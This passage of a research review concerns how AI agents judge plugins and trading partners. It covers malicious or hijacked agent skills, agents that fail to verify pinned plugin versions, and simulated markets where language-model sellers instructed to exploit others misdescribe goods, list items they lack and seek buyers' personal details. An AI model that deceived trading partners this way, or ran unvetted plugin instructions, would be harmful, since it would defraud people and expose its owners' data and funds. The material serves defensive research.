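Anyone who knew who had written the originals could have spotted the clones by the publisher's name. Checking the name is less useful when someone else has taken control of the real publisher's repository, because the name stays the same. This happened to the developer whose access token was stolen in the TrojanPony campaign. According to AIR, outsiders could also take over the repositories behind another 925 skills, affecting 134,000 agents.

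The agent also has to find the right publisher. If it searches for a skill by product name, as users of AIR's test skill might have done for Google's design tool, it may find a third party's skill that uses the same name. A well-known name is strong evidence only if the agent has confirmed that the company published this plugin and still controls it.

### The check and the code that runs

Several of these cases arose because an accurate check covered only one version of a plugin at one moment, and the agent later ran something else. Attackers changed the skill in Zenity's case, while in AIR's test only the page the skill linked to changed. A bridge's settings can similarly change between a check and a payment.

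An agent's plugins often change without anyone deciding to update them. Red Hat explains that reinstalling a Claude Code plugin fetches whatever is in its repository at that moment, unless the version is pinned. Trent (2026) reports in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex update plugins automatically by default. Automatic updates can bring security fixes as well as attacks, so turning them off can delay those fixes.

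The usual safeguard is version pinning, in which the marketplace reviews one version and records its commit hash, a 40-character fingerprint of an exact snapshot of the files. CopilotKit's *TanStack Supply Chain Attack and How to Lock Down GitHub Actions* explains that a version label such as "v4" is a poor substitute because whoever takes over the author's account can move the label to different code. They cannot change the code that a commit hash identifies.

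A pin protects the user only if the agent enforces it. On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* showed that four leading coding agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore deliver different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. Because plugins updated automatically, a harmless one already on a user's computer could become malicious without the user doing anything.

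The repair is for the agent to check which version it has after fetching the code, and to stop if that version does not match the pin. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, calls this a one-line fix and reports how each company had responded by 21 September, about three months after AIR notified them.

| Agent | Company | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
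| Codex | OpenAI | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | No fix released |
| Gemini CLI | Google | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product |

AIR argues that a marketplace cannot fully solve the problem, because the missing check belongs inside the agent. This seems right, so "pinned" on a marketplace page describes the code the marketplace reviewed. The agent's own software determines whether the agent will run that same code, and the owner has to keep that software up to date.

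### What pinning, provenance and re-checking can repair

Signed provenance records which repository and build process produced a package. It can show that a skill carrying Google's name did not come from Google, but not that the code is safe. TrojanPony's fake skills began their infection with a well-known text editor's genuine update program, which then loaded the attacker's code. The update program's signature was valid but did not cover the code it loaded.

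Provenance can also point to the wrong owner. npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, lets package authors authorize a repository to publish new versions. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that attackers could have hijacked more than 1,500 packages by claiming repository names that had become available again. GitHub, which owns npm, responded by making unvalidated permissions expire after 48 hours. The packages were not agent plugins, but any system that identifies publishers by repository name could have the same weakness.

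The table compares the three remedies across the cases above for an agent that verifies the pin, as the repaired versions of Claude Code and Codex do.

| Case | Pinned version | Signed provenance | New scan after every change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR's test skill | No help, because the skill itself did not change | Shows that Google did not publish it | Helps only if the scan includes linked pages |
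| Clones that turned malicious | Keeps earlier users on the harmless version | Helps users who know the original author | Helps if the scanner recognises the new instructions |
| TrojanPony's fake skills | No help, because they were malicious from the start | Helps users who know the original author | Little help, because three scanners passed one of them |
| Repositories that outsiders took over | Keeps earlier users on the honest version | Little help, because the repository is the genuine one | Helps if the scanner recognises the new code |

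None of the three would reliably have stopped every case, and the problem in the first row is the hardest to fix. Anthropic's documentation warns that skills which fetch outside web pages are risky because the pages can change after someone has vetted the skill. The Hacker News advises owners to examine what a skill points to as well as what it contains, get skills through a single source they control, and check again whenever anything changes. A skill that includes all its instructions is much easier to pin than one that sends the agent elsewhere for them.

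Pinning also creates work, because somebody has to review each new version before moving the pin. An owner who approves every update without reading it gains only a delay, though that can help if other people discover an attack first.

### How common are malicious plugins?

Published figures range from less than 0.2% to more than 13%, mainly because they count different things. In the largest count, the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills from public repositories (Palmer, 2026, *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*). Trent summarises a separate analysis of nearly 100,000.

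| Count | Skills examined | Skills found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESET, suspicious | 900,000 | More than 25,000 | About 2.8% |
| ESET, blocked as malicious | 900,000 | More than 3,000 | About 0.33% |
| Analysis reported by Trent, confirmed malicious | Nearly 100,000 | 157 | About 0.16% |

Snyk reported the highest figure, finding a critical issue in 13.4% of the skills it examined. These issues included malware, but also exposed secrets, such as a password that an honest author had left in a file by mistake. Careless authors can harm users too, but because the figure includes their mistakes, it doesn't measure how many plugin authors are malicious.

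VirusTotal's 35,878 skills would be a poor basis for estimating what share of all skills are dangerous, because people choose which files to submit. They may submit more of the skills they already suspect, which would make the estimate too high. They may also miss dangerous ones. According to IT之家, nobody had submitted the malicious TrojanPony files to VirusTotal by late November.

The rates can also change quickly. ESET's count of malicious skills rose from about 600 to more than 3,000 during the first half of 2026, although part of the increase may be due to growth in the total number of skills. In the analysis that Trent reports, a single attacker was responsible for more than half of the 157 malicious skills, so without that attacker the rate would have been less than half as high.

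On ESET's figures, the odds that a randomly chosen skill is not malicious are about 299 to 1. That is enough for an agent that stands to gain $5 and could lose $1,000, which needs odds of 200 to 1. But a plugin that inherits the agent's permissions can take everything the agent can reach. If that is worth $10,000, the agent needs odds of 2,000 to 1 for the same $5 gain, and neither ESET's count nor the smaller analysis supports odds that high. The risk also grows with each installation, so an agent that installed 20 skills at random would have about a 6.5% chance of installing at least one malicious skill.

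However, agents do not choose skills at random. Attackers copy popular skills and inflate their download counts, so an agent that favours popular names may encounter malicious skills more often than these rates suggest. A marketplace lowers the risk by removing the malicious skills it finds, but any that its scanners miss remain available. ESET's count of 3,000 includes only skills it blocked, so it does not measure how many went undetected.

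## How well do agents judge the sellers they deal with?

An agent that buys goods or services often deals directly with the seller, whereas an agent choosing a plugin sees download counts and scan results. The buying agent has to decide whether to pay based on a price, a description and perhaps a record of past sales. Researchers have built markets in which language models act as both buyers and sellers, to compare what the buyers decided with what the sellers were actually doing.

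### Reading a seller's prices

In March 2026, Erlei and Meub reported an experiment on credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after the purchase. Four copies of GPT-5.1 acted as expert sellers and four as buyers. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be small or big, and only the sellers could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller $2 and solved only small problems, and an expensive one cost $6 and solved both kinds. A solved problem was worth $10 to the buyer, who had to pay even if the treatment failed. A buyer who stayed out of the market received $1.60.

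If the buyer can verify which treatment the seller carried out, the seller has to charge the price of that treatment. The seller can still choose the wrong treatment, and its margins (price minus cost) show which one it would rather sell.

| Prices, cheap and dear | Margins | What a selfish seller does | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 and $7 | $1 and $1 | Has no reason to cheat | $5, if the seller is honest |
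| $3 and $8 | $1 and $2 | Always sells the dear treatment | $2 |
| $4 and $7 | $2 and $1 | Always sells the cheap treatment | $1 |

Raising the price of the expensive treatment from $7 to $8 costs the buyer $3 on average, because the seller now has a reason to sell that treatment to people with small problems. Prices of $4 and $7 look much like $3 and $7 but are even worse for the buyer. The seller will leave every big problem unsolved, so the buyer would do better not to buy.

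The GPT-5.1 buyers judged sellers mainly by how high their prices were. In markets that lasted one round, sellers with no stated objective charged about $4 and $7, and every buyer accepted. Selfish sellers, whose instructions said only to maximise their own payoff, charged about $5 and $9, and every buyer refused. The selfish sellers' margins were the same at both prices, and an honest seller charging those prices would have left the buyer $3 on average.

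Only the first of the buyers' two decisions was a mistake in practice, because the selfish sellers also intended to cheat. The standard theory counts both decisions as wrong. Equal margins remove a reason to cheat, but an indifferent seller may cheat anyway. Outside the laboratory, an agent would also have to estimate the seller's costs before it could compare margins.

### Reputation and liability

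In the markets that lasted 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices. When sellers were selfish and could charge for either treatment regardless of which they gave, nearly all buyers were taking part by the fourth round. These sellers kept giving almost everyone the cheap treatment.

In half of these markets, sellers kept the same name throughout, so a buyer could recognise one that had let it down. Buyers did not share ratings. With selfish sellers, the four buyers together earned an average of $160 over the 16 rounds when sellers were anonymous and $55 when they were recognisable. They would have earned $102 by staying out of the market. When sellers had no stated objective, buyers instead earned $103 with anonymous sellers and $184 with recognisable ones. Whether recognising sellers helped buyers therefore depended on one sentence in the sellers' instructions, which a real buyer would not see.

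Erlei and Meub compared these results with a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, who put people in almost the same market. The table shows how often sellers gave the cheap treatment, or intended to, when the problem was big.

| Safeguard | People | GPT-5.1, no stated objective | GPT-5.1, selfish | GPT-5.1, instructed to care only about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 99.8% | 100% | 1.7% |
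| Recognisable sellers | 64% | 86.7% | 100% | 4.6% |
| Verifiable treatment | 53% | 100% | 97.0% | 0.2% |
| Both | 36% | 99.4% | 100% | 2.3% |

People cheated less as the researchers added safeguards. GPT-5.1 cheated almost always or almost never, depending on its instructions, and the safeguards made little difference. GPT-5.1 buyers also tended to choose the same seller. In a given round, a seller with any customers typically had about three of the four GPT-5.1 buyers, compared with about 1.5 human buyers. If agents all pick the lowest price, a dishonest seller can reach most of them by undercutting everyone else.

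Liability worked better. It required sellers to solve the buyer's problem, although they could still overcharge. In one-round markets with no safeguards, buyers refused every seller except those instructed to maximise the two sides' combined payoff. With liability, every buyer took part whatever the sellers' instructions were. Selfish sellers kept most of the gain from this trade, because they charged about $8 for either treatment, which left buyers $2, or 40 cents more than they got by staying out.

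A buyer protected this way doesn't need to work out the seller's motives. But the experiment enforced liability perfectly, because sellers could not leave a big problem unsolved. Erlei and Meub note that outside the laboratory it is often impossible to prove that an expert was fraudulent or negligent.

### A second-hand market with dishonest sellers

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated something closer to an ordinary online marketplace. In each of three markets, 100 agents bought and sold second-hand goods for 30 simulated days. All the agents in a market used the same model. The researchers then copied each market, switched 20 of its agents to a model being tested, and ran the copy for another seven days. In each copy, the 20 agents had ordinary instructions, added deadlines, or added instructions to exploit other traders. Testing five models with these three sets of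 instructions in all three markets required 45 continuations.

The benchmark counts six types of failure:

- overstating an item's condition
- listing an item the seller does not have
- promising one item to several buyers
- confirming a deal before the required evidence is available
- sharing personal details, or asking to pay or talk outside the platform
- making a claim about reputation that the platform's records do not support

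Buyers can also fail in some of these ways, but the benchmark's main results are about how sellers behave. The table shows what share of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through even though the item was unavailable or the seller had overstated its condition.

| Model controlling the seller | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
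| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

Most of the increase in bad deals under instructions to exploit others came from dishonesty. Under ordinary instructions, 126 of the 141 bad deals involved an item the seller had already sold to someone else. This is usually a failure of competence, since the platform did not reserve items after a sale was agreed and sellers had to keep track themselves. The other 15, or 1.6% of all agreed deals, involved an item the seller had never held or had described as better than it was. Under instructions to exploit others, there were 244 deals of this kind, or 22%.

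A buyer on this platform could not see which instructions a seller had. It also could not infer much from the seller's model, because GPT-5.4 was among the most reliable sellers under ordinary instructions and by far the worst under hostile ones.

### What the buyers did with the evidence

Wang and colleagues report that a buyer could inspect an item at a meeting before confirming the purchase, but the inspection tool returned a quality figure stored with the listing and did not check the item. If the seller had no matching item, the simulator had generated that figure within the range the seller claimed. The figure agreed with the seller's description in 16,357 of 16,396 inspections.

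In one deal, a seller listed a vacuum cleaner it did not own and asked the buyer seven times for a phone number and six times for advance payment. The buyer, which ran on GPT-5.5, offered $150 in cash and inspected the purchase, but the inspection could not reveal that there was no vacuum cleaner. Buyers who paid after a clean inspection were therefore relying on a check that honest and dishonest sellers passed equally often, and they had not been told this.

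Inspections contradicted the seller in only 38 deals involving the tested agents under hostile instructions. Buyers cancelled 31 of these deals and completed six. This suggests that agents usually act on clear evidence against a seller, though the sample is small.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if inspections had revealed every problem and buyers had always refused bad goods. Instructions to exploit others raised a tested agent's average weekly earnings from about $20 to $33 in the original results, but only from $17.65 to $18.18 in this calculation, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A working inspection might therefore remove nearly all the profit from cheating. However, the calculation relies on an assumption about how buyers would respond, and the original increase also can't be distinguished from zero if the researchers include a few transactions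 with extreme recorded costs.

Buyers also gave up their protection unnecessarily by confirming deals too early. The platform closes a deal only after both sides confirm, and in the original 30-day markets some deals closed before the scheduled delivery, or before a scheduled meeting with no earlier inspection. This happened in 6.6% of agreed deals between GPT-5.5 agents, 6.0% between GPT-5.4-mini agents and 31% between DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents. Ordinary software could prevent this by blocking confirmation until the delivery date.

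Agents were much better at ignoring invented reputations. In the same three markets, traders made 282 unsupported claims about their reputations that reached other agents. The researchers found no case in which the recipient acted on one, though their method would miss a claim that influenced a decision without leaving a trace. Boasts swayed agents far more easily when they were choosing tools, possibly because the marketplace let agents look up a trader's profile, whereas agents choosing a tool often have only its description to go on. The researchers did not test this explanation.

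Most attempts to obtain personal details or move a deal off the platform failed too. Under hostile instructions, GPT-5.4 delivered 947 messages that requested or disclosed personal details, or proposed paying or talking elsewhere. Someone provided the requested details, or the two sides agreed to pay outside the platform and proceeded with the deal, in only 15 cases. Some of the messages volunteered the sender's own details without requesting anything, so 15 in 947 understates how often a request succeeded.

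Deadlines may have made buyers less careful. When the tested agents had to buy within a few days, the share of their completed purchases linked to a seller's overstatement, missing item or double promise rose from 13.5% to 19.3%. In nearly all of these purchases, the seller had also promised the item to someone else. The increase fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.06).

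### Would sellers cheat at the end?

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested whether language-model sellers would exploit weaknesses in a reputation system, including by cheating just before leaving the market. Their simulated market had ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, and lasted ten rounds. Good products cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while poor ones cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller could earn $6 by selling a poor product as a good one, compared with $4 by selling a good product honestly.

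The paper reports that every seller planned to cheat at the end of the game. This comes from a hypothetical question that the researchers asked outside the game. They asked sellers to imagine that the current round was the last and that the platform would then delete their reputations. All the sellers said they would switch to poor products to maximise profit.

The sellers' conduct in the market was less clear-cut. The number of poor products was highest in the first round, at about 48, and then stayed between 10 and 13 a round. The reported counts show no surge in the last round, although the sellers' written reasoning discussed deception more in rounds eight to ten. On eBay, negative feedback about sellers rose by 44% before they left, according to a 2010 study by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu that Lei and colleagues cite.

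The experiment shows almost nothing about buyers' judgement, because they bought every product on offer. They had a combined budget of $600 a round and spent less than half of it in an average round, buying about 36 products at no more than $8 each. Buying everything was a reasonable policy, since a genuine good product gained the buyer $4 and a fake lost $4, so buying was profitable as long as more than half were genuine. In an average run, about 46 of 357 purchases, or 13%, were fakes. Because bad ratings never lost a seller a sale, the experiment could not show whether sellers would have been kept honest by buyers who used reputation carefully.

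In a second version of the market, a seller that advertised a good product could stake $8 on the claim, and a buyer who received a poor one could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. Cheating brought in $2 more than honesty, so by the formula for stakes, an $8 stake deters cheating if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. Fakes fell from about 46 to 14 per run, and both buyers and sellers earned more.

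This is encouraging, but the simulation settled every challenge correctly, and the results were sensitive to details. In other trials, the researchers opened a message channel between sellers and posted news of financial pressure there. These markets averaged fewer than ten fakes without stakes, so adding the messages was associated with a larger drop in fakes than introducing stakes was. When the news was about a price war, stakes made no clear difference (8.0 fakes compared with 9.8).

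### Knowing whom to distrust

An agent can form an accurate opinion of another party and still make a poor decision. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a negotiation game. Five agents bargained over the terms of a project. A deal needed four votes, and one agent secretly wanted no deal. The same five agents played 20 games and gave each other trust scores after each one. Only these scores carried over to the next game.

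By the fifth game in the main setting, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments. But between 47% and 65% of the games ended without a deal, depending on the model, the setting and the scoring method. Every game had a deal that was acceptable to all four honest parties, who could have passed it without the saboteur.

The agents' reasoning shows how this happened. Some hoped for a better offer, so they rejected an acceptable one from a party they trusted. Others assumed that the saboteur's opposition would defeat the deal, so they voted against it too, although the honest parties had enough votes to pass it.

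The largest improvement came when the researchers told agents how to use the scores. In one setting, xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast reached a deal in 45.5% of games without trust scores and in 68.5% with scores and guidance. To test whether the guidance had simply produced better scores, Sarker and colleagues gave guided agents the scores that unguided agents had formed. In the same setting, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on the scoring method, so most of the benefit came from using the scores differently. Guidance with uninformative scores did not produce a reliable gain.

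The benefit also depended on the model. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash generally formed more accurate scores than Grok but gained less from them. One of the three scoring methods applied the beta formula to the language model's counts of good and bad behaviour. This usually worked about as well as letting the model calculate the scores itself.

Rejecting a good deal in this game is a kind of false refusal, but unlike in a purchase, nobody can steal a payment. The lesson for buyers is that an agent told to assess a seller also needs a rule for acting on the assessment. An agent might correctly conclude that the unfamiliar bridge is 97% likely to be honest and then use it to save $5, because its instructions don't require a higher probability.

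### Finding a good offer and bargaining over it

A buyer also has to find sellers worth judging. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulation from Microsoft, customers' agents searched for restaurants and contractors and wrote to them for details. The largest markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase succeeded only if the business offered everything the customer wanted, including extras such as outdoor seating or live music. Otherwise, the customer lost the money they had paid.

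In trials of how well agents matched needs to offers, leading models with an ordinary search tool did better than a simple rule that chose the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored the extras. When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the best possible result. Customer agents did worse when the search returned more options, and most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw.

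In *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a classifieds market for employees in its San Francisco office for a week, with a Claude model bargaining over real goods for each person. NDTV's *Anthropic Ran Strange AI Marketplace With Agents Buying And Selling* reports that 69 employees took part in December 2025, each with $100 to spend. ForkLog's *Anthropic Tests an AI Agent Marketplace* reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 without human involvement, and that the employees then exchanged the items.

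Stronger models got better prices. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 earned sellers $2.68 more per item than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and saved buyers $2.45. These amounts are substantial given that the average deal was about $22. People with the weaker agent did not clearly notice their disadvantage, so principals may be unable to judge how well their agents bargain, which would make the bargaining itself a credence good.

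The trial is weaker evidence about trust between strangers, because everyone worked for the same company and could track down a colleague who failed to hand over the goods. An employee therefore had much less reason to cheat than an anonymous seller does.

### How far do simulated markets carry over?

Wang and colleagues say their results are not estimates of fraud rates on real platforms, so an agent should not use 15.4% or 33.4% as the starting probability that a stranger will cheat. Those figures depend on the instructions the researchers chose, and nobody knows what share of real sellers' agents have similar instructions.

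Real customers also try things that a simulation may leave out. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small office shop, and employees talked it into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. In the GPT-4o market, the platform fixed all prices, so nobody could have talked a seller into a bad price.

Another difference is that a real stranger may use any model or be a person, while the credence-goods and GPT-4o experiments used the same model on both sides. A buyer that judges copies of itself well may do worse against a seller running on a different model. In the negotiation game, detection rates varied with the opponent's model. With the same scoring method and guidance, agents identified a Gemini saboteur in 96.6% to 98.8% of assessments and a Grok saboteur in 89.2% to 96.0%.

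Some findings have support from outside the simulations. Besides the eBay evidence about departing sellers, Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which stakes reduced cheating by language-model sellers facing human buyers. That makes it more likely that stakes would help in a real market where someone can settle challenges reliably. The case for relying on reputation or verification is weaker, because both reduced cheating among people but neither did so consistently with GPT-5.1.

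That difference from people does not make the simulation wrong, because real agent markets will contain language models too. It matters more whether newer models, with different instructions, behave like the ones tested. Erlei and Meub used a single model, so other models may not share its tendency to shop on price. The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, appeared only in the second-hand market, and relays were already selling GPT-6 Astra by October 2026. The researchers also ran each of the 45 continuations only once. When they repeated individual decisions with the same inputs, 4% to 8% of the agents' actions changed, and such changes could add up over a week of trading.

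Finally, these experiments mostly tested judgements of honesty and quality rather than identity. The platform or organisers always knew which account belonged to which trader, and no reported result required a buyer to tell a genuine shop's website from an imitation. An agent could do well in all of these markets and still send $1,000 to a site posing as a bridge it has used for months.

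## How much should an agent risk on incomplete evidence?

An agent often has to decide how much to risk on a stranger before it has all the evidence it wants. Published proposals take three approaches. The agent can risk more as the stranger's reputation improves, require stronger proof as the amount at risk grows, or assume that anyone may fail and cap its loss.

### Letting a good record earn more trust

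Relying on reputation can reduce customers' monitoring costs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a framework in which a party with a thin record faces spending caps and mandatory oversight, while one with a strong record works with little intervention. A record can also provide evidence of qualities that nobody knows how to prove, such as good judgement. A party that expects to earn more from a better reputation also has a reason to protect it.

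Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, point out that a better reputation also gives its owner more to steal. In their model, customers entrust an operator with an amount v in each period. The operator earns a fee f on each dollar, could steal a share θ of the money, and would have to pay K to start again afterward. If we leave out the cost of providing good service, stealing pays more than one period of honest work when

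(θ − f) × v > K

Suppose a bridge charges 0.5%, its operator could steal everything it handles in a day, and starting again would cost $20,000. If the bridge handles $10,000 a day, theft would lose money. If it handles $1 million a day, theft would bring in $980,000 after the cost of restarting, compared with $5,000 in fees. An operator who also counted the future fees it would give up would need to expect about 196 more days at that volume for honesty to pay better.

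Reputation therefore works best on operators who expect to trade for a long time and would lose a lot by starting over. Gatta and colleagues add that the punishment is weaker if a cheat can keep trading under its old name, because its score falls but it keeps its long record.

The model also includes a stake that grows with the amount handled. If restarting and locking up money were both free, an operator that cared only about the current day would need to stake at least 99.5% of what it handled. But locking up that much money is expensive, and honest operators would have to pay for it too. This is a theoretical result, and an outsider to a real bridge would struggle to estimate K or its operator's plans.

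### Asking for proof that matches the stakes

A check is worth more when more money depends on it. If an agent is 99.9% sure that a provider is honest and would otherwise go ahead, a perfect check saves it an expected $1 on a $1,000 payment and $1,000 on a $1 million payment. A $50 check is therefore worth buying only for the larger payment. Proof can also help with a newcomer who has no record.

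*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) applies this idea to hiring software agents. In its example, a customer needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. One candidate has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but automated tools checked all of that work. The other has completed only 50 debugging tasks but also 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate confirmed by human experts. A single overall score would probably favour the first candidate. AgentReputation favours the second because it keeps a separate record for each kind of work and gives more weight to stricter checks. It could reject the first candidate or ask it for a larger stake.

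Shi and colleagues propose a general formula that divides trust by risk. Trust is the product of two scores, one for the information the agent received and one for its plan. The agent acts alone if the ratio is high, asks a person if it is moderate, and refuses if it is low. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give trust of 0.72, and a risk of 0.6 makes the ratio 1.2. But these numbers have no natural units, so the result depends on how someone chose the scales and thresholds. The decision rule based on gains and losses avoids this problem, although the agent still has to estimate the probability that the other party is honest.

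*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that the agent divide a task until it can verify every piece. This works for software, where tests can check each part, but not for a blockchain bridge, because no test of a finished transfer shows how well the operator will guard its keys in the future.

### Capping the loss

Capping the amount at risk limits the damage even when the agent's judgement is wrong. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a payment system built on this principle. Each participant extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of trust from payer to seller has enough unused capacity.

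Suppose the only links from honest participants to a cheat are two links worth $10 each. Honest participants can then have at most $20 at risk with the cheat at any one time. The cheat can create thousands of Sybil identities that trust one another without limit, but every payment from an honest participant still has to cross one of the two links. If the payer reports a bad result, the system permanently removes the capacity that the payment used. A good or neutral report frees that capacity for another payment.

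In tests on a network built from 2026 Ethereum transactions, with up to 10,000 simulated Sybil identities, a prototype kept losses within the limit. Approving a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21. The system needs some honest participants to start from, and it relies on customers to notice cheating. A customer who unknowingly receives a cheap model's answers from a relay may report a good result, which frees the capacity for the relay to cheat again.

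Bridges can cap losses with a rate limit, which restricts how much money can leave in a given period, and an emergency stop. Ahmadvand and colleagues give the most that a thief can take as

loss ≤ min(V, C + r × t)

Here V is the value the bridge holds, C is the starting allowance, r is the rate at which the allowance refills, and t is the time until someone stops the bridge. A thief can take the whole allowance at once and then whatever refills before the stop. With a $1 million allowance, a refill of $1 million a day and a stop after one hour, a thief can take at most $1 million plus one twenty-fourth of $1 million, or about $1.04 million. If nobody noticed for 30 days, the limit would be $31 million.

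The researchers used these settings to replay 65 past thefts in a computer model. They also tested a 48-hour delay on changes made with the owner's key, and the other controls in their bridge rubric.

| Controls in the model | Total losses | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.52 billion | None |
| Rate limit and emergency stop | $123 million | 28.6-fold |
| Rate limit, stop and delay on changes | $120 million | 29.3-fold |
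| The same, plus the rubric's other controls against posture failures | $33 million | 105-fold |

The $33 million figure depends as heavily on hindsight as the rubric does. In the model, its controls completely stopped 28 of the 29 posture failures. Nearly all the remaining losses came from 36 code failures, where only the caps applied. The $120 million figure is a better guide to future attacks, since setting a rate limit doesn't require knowing how the thief will get in.

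Even so, it assumes that the limit covers the routes by which money can leave and that the thief cannot remove the limit. If the limit had held in every replay, 65 thefts could have taken at most about $68 million. The $120 million total therefore includes money that left by routes the limit did not cover. The model allows for routes outside the bridge's own contracts.

The reduction also depends on the settings, and falls to 18-fold with a $5 million allowance and a stop after a day. The paper also reports a 59-fold reduction with a one-day stop, but this must refer to the full set of controls, because a slower stop can't improve on the 29-fold reduction from caps alone. Two reviewers checked 22 thefts against published accounts and agreed with the model's outcome in 20.

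A real bridge may also choose a much looser limit. The rubric gives full marks to any daily limit of up to 5% of the bridge's holdings, or $50 million for a bridge holding $1 billion. A $1 million limit would protect that bridge better, but a customer withdrawing $3 million would have to wait at least two days. The replay measured only what thieves took, so it doesn't show how much such delays would hurt honest customers.

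An agent can control how much it sends through a bridge. It can often read the bridge's own limits on the blockchain, but it can't impose them. A limit on the bridge's total loss also doesn't protect any particular customer, because the agent's $1,000 could be part of the first $1.04 million to disappear.

### What a small trial can reveal

The simplest way to send less is to start with a small deal. The stranger can't use Sybil identities to invent the result, as it could with a published record.

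Trials are better at exposing serious incompetence than smaller faults. A bridge that loses one transfer in ten has only a 12% chance of completing 20 small trials without a loss. If it loses one in a hundred, that chance rises to 82%, but the bridge is still too unreliable for an agent that saves only $5 on each $1,000.

A dishonest operator can choose which payment to steal. If it steals a trial payment, it gets $10 and loses the customer. If it expects more than one trial customer in a hundred to return with $1,000, it makes more by waiting. A successful trial therefore rules out only a thief who is impatient or doesn't expect the customer to return.

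The model by Gatta and colleagues suggests another reason to doubt a clean trial. In the model, an operator decides whether to steal based on the total money its customers have entrusted to it, and one customer's $10 hardly changes that total. The operator may have been honest during the trial only because the total was not yet large enough to be worth stealing.

The trial also has to resemble the real job. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that an agent can build its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Chishti and colleagues keep separate records because skill at debugging does not establish skill at security auditing. Similarly, a successful transfer on one route is weak evidence of a bridge's settings on another.

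Instalments can protect an agent even if they reveal nothing about the operator's honesty. Suppose the agent sends its $1,000 in 20 payments of $50 and waits for each to arrive before sending the next. A thief can now take at most $50, but the agent still saves $5 if everything arrives. The probability that the operator is honest now needs to be only 50/55, or about 91%, instead of 99.5%. Sending just $50 in total would not lower the required probability, because the saving would shrink along with the loss.

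This works only if the money is safe once it arrives, as ordinary USDC would be. Minted tokens could still lose their backing later. If the fee for each extra transfer is 25 cents, the 19 extra transfers cost $4.75, which uses up nearly all of the saving.

### Spending limits tied to scores

Several proposals would raise limits automatically as a party builds up a record. The most specific is *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026). It gives each agent a score out of 100, based equally on checks of its code, its success rate, the consistency of its behaviour, its time in service and its history of unusual activity. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard, and was due to expire on 26 September 2026.

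| Score | Limit per payment | Limit per day | Minimum wait before the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | $0 | $0 | None |
| 20–39 | $10 | $50 | 7 days |
| 40–59 | $100 | $500 | 14 days |
| 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 30 days |
| 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 | Top level |

The waiting periods are meant to stop an agent from quickly building a good score and then abusing it. The draft also caps each developer's total daily spending, to keep developers from getting around the limits by using many agents.

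These scores apply to the agent that pays, but an agent choosing a bridge needs to judge the party it is paying. The draft provides little help with that. It flags a payment to an unfamiliar recipient as unusual only after the agent has made at least five payments, and the flag is only informational.

If a marketplace applied the same levels to sellers, a dishonest seller would need at least 51 days to go from the $10 level to the $50,000 level. It could handle $1,000 payments honestly, then steal 50 times as much in one payment after its last promotion. Smaller steps between levels would reduce this reward. Xiong and colleagues found that a false report costs little, so a limit based on ERC-8004 scores would also be cheap to raise dishonestly.

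The proposals differ greatly in how much testing they have had.

| Proposal | What it does | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge limits (Ahmadvand and colleagues) | Cap how much can leave a bridge | Replay of 65 past thefts in a model |
| AgentValve | Caps payments by available trust | Working prototype with simulated attacks |
| Reputation model (Gatta and colleagues) | Shows when cheating pays | Mathematical analysis and numerical examples |
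| Sharif's draft | Raises a payer's limits with its score | Specification only |
| AgentReputation | Ties access, stakes and checks to records for each kind of task | Concept only |
| *Intelligent AI Delegation* | Gives more authority to parties with better records | Concept only |
| Trust-to-risk ratio (Shi and colleagues) | Chooses between acting, asking and refusing | Concept only |

The two proposals that researchers have tested most directly both cap losses, partly because a cap is easier to test. A simulation can check whether losses stay below a stated figure, but it can't show how many real strangers would wait for a larger prize before cheating.

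### Official guidance and human approval

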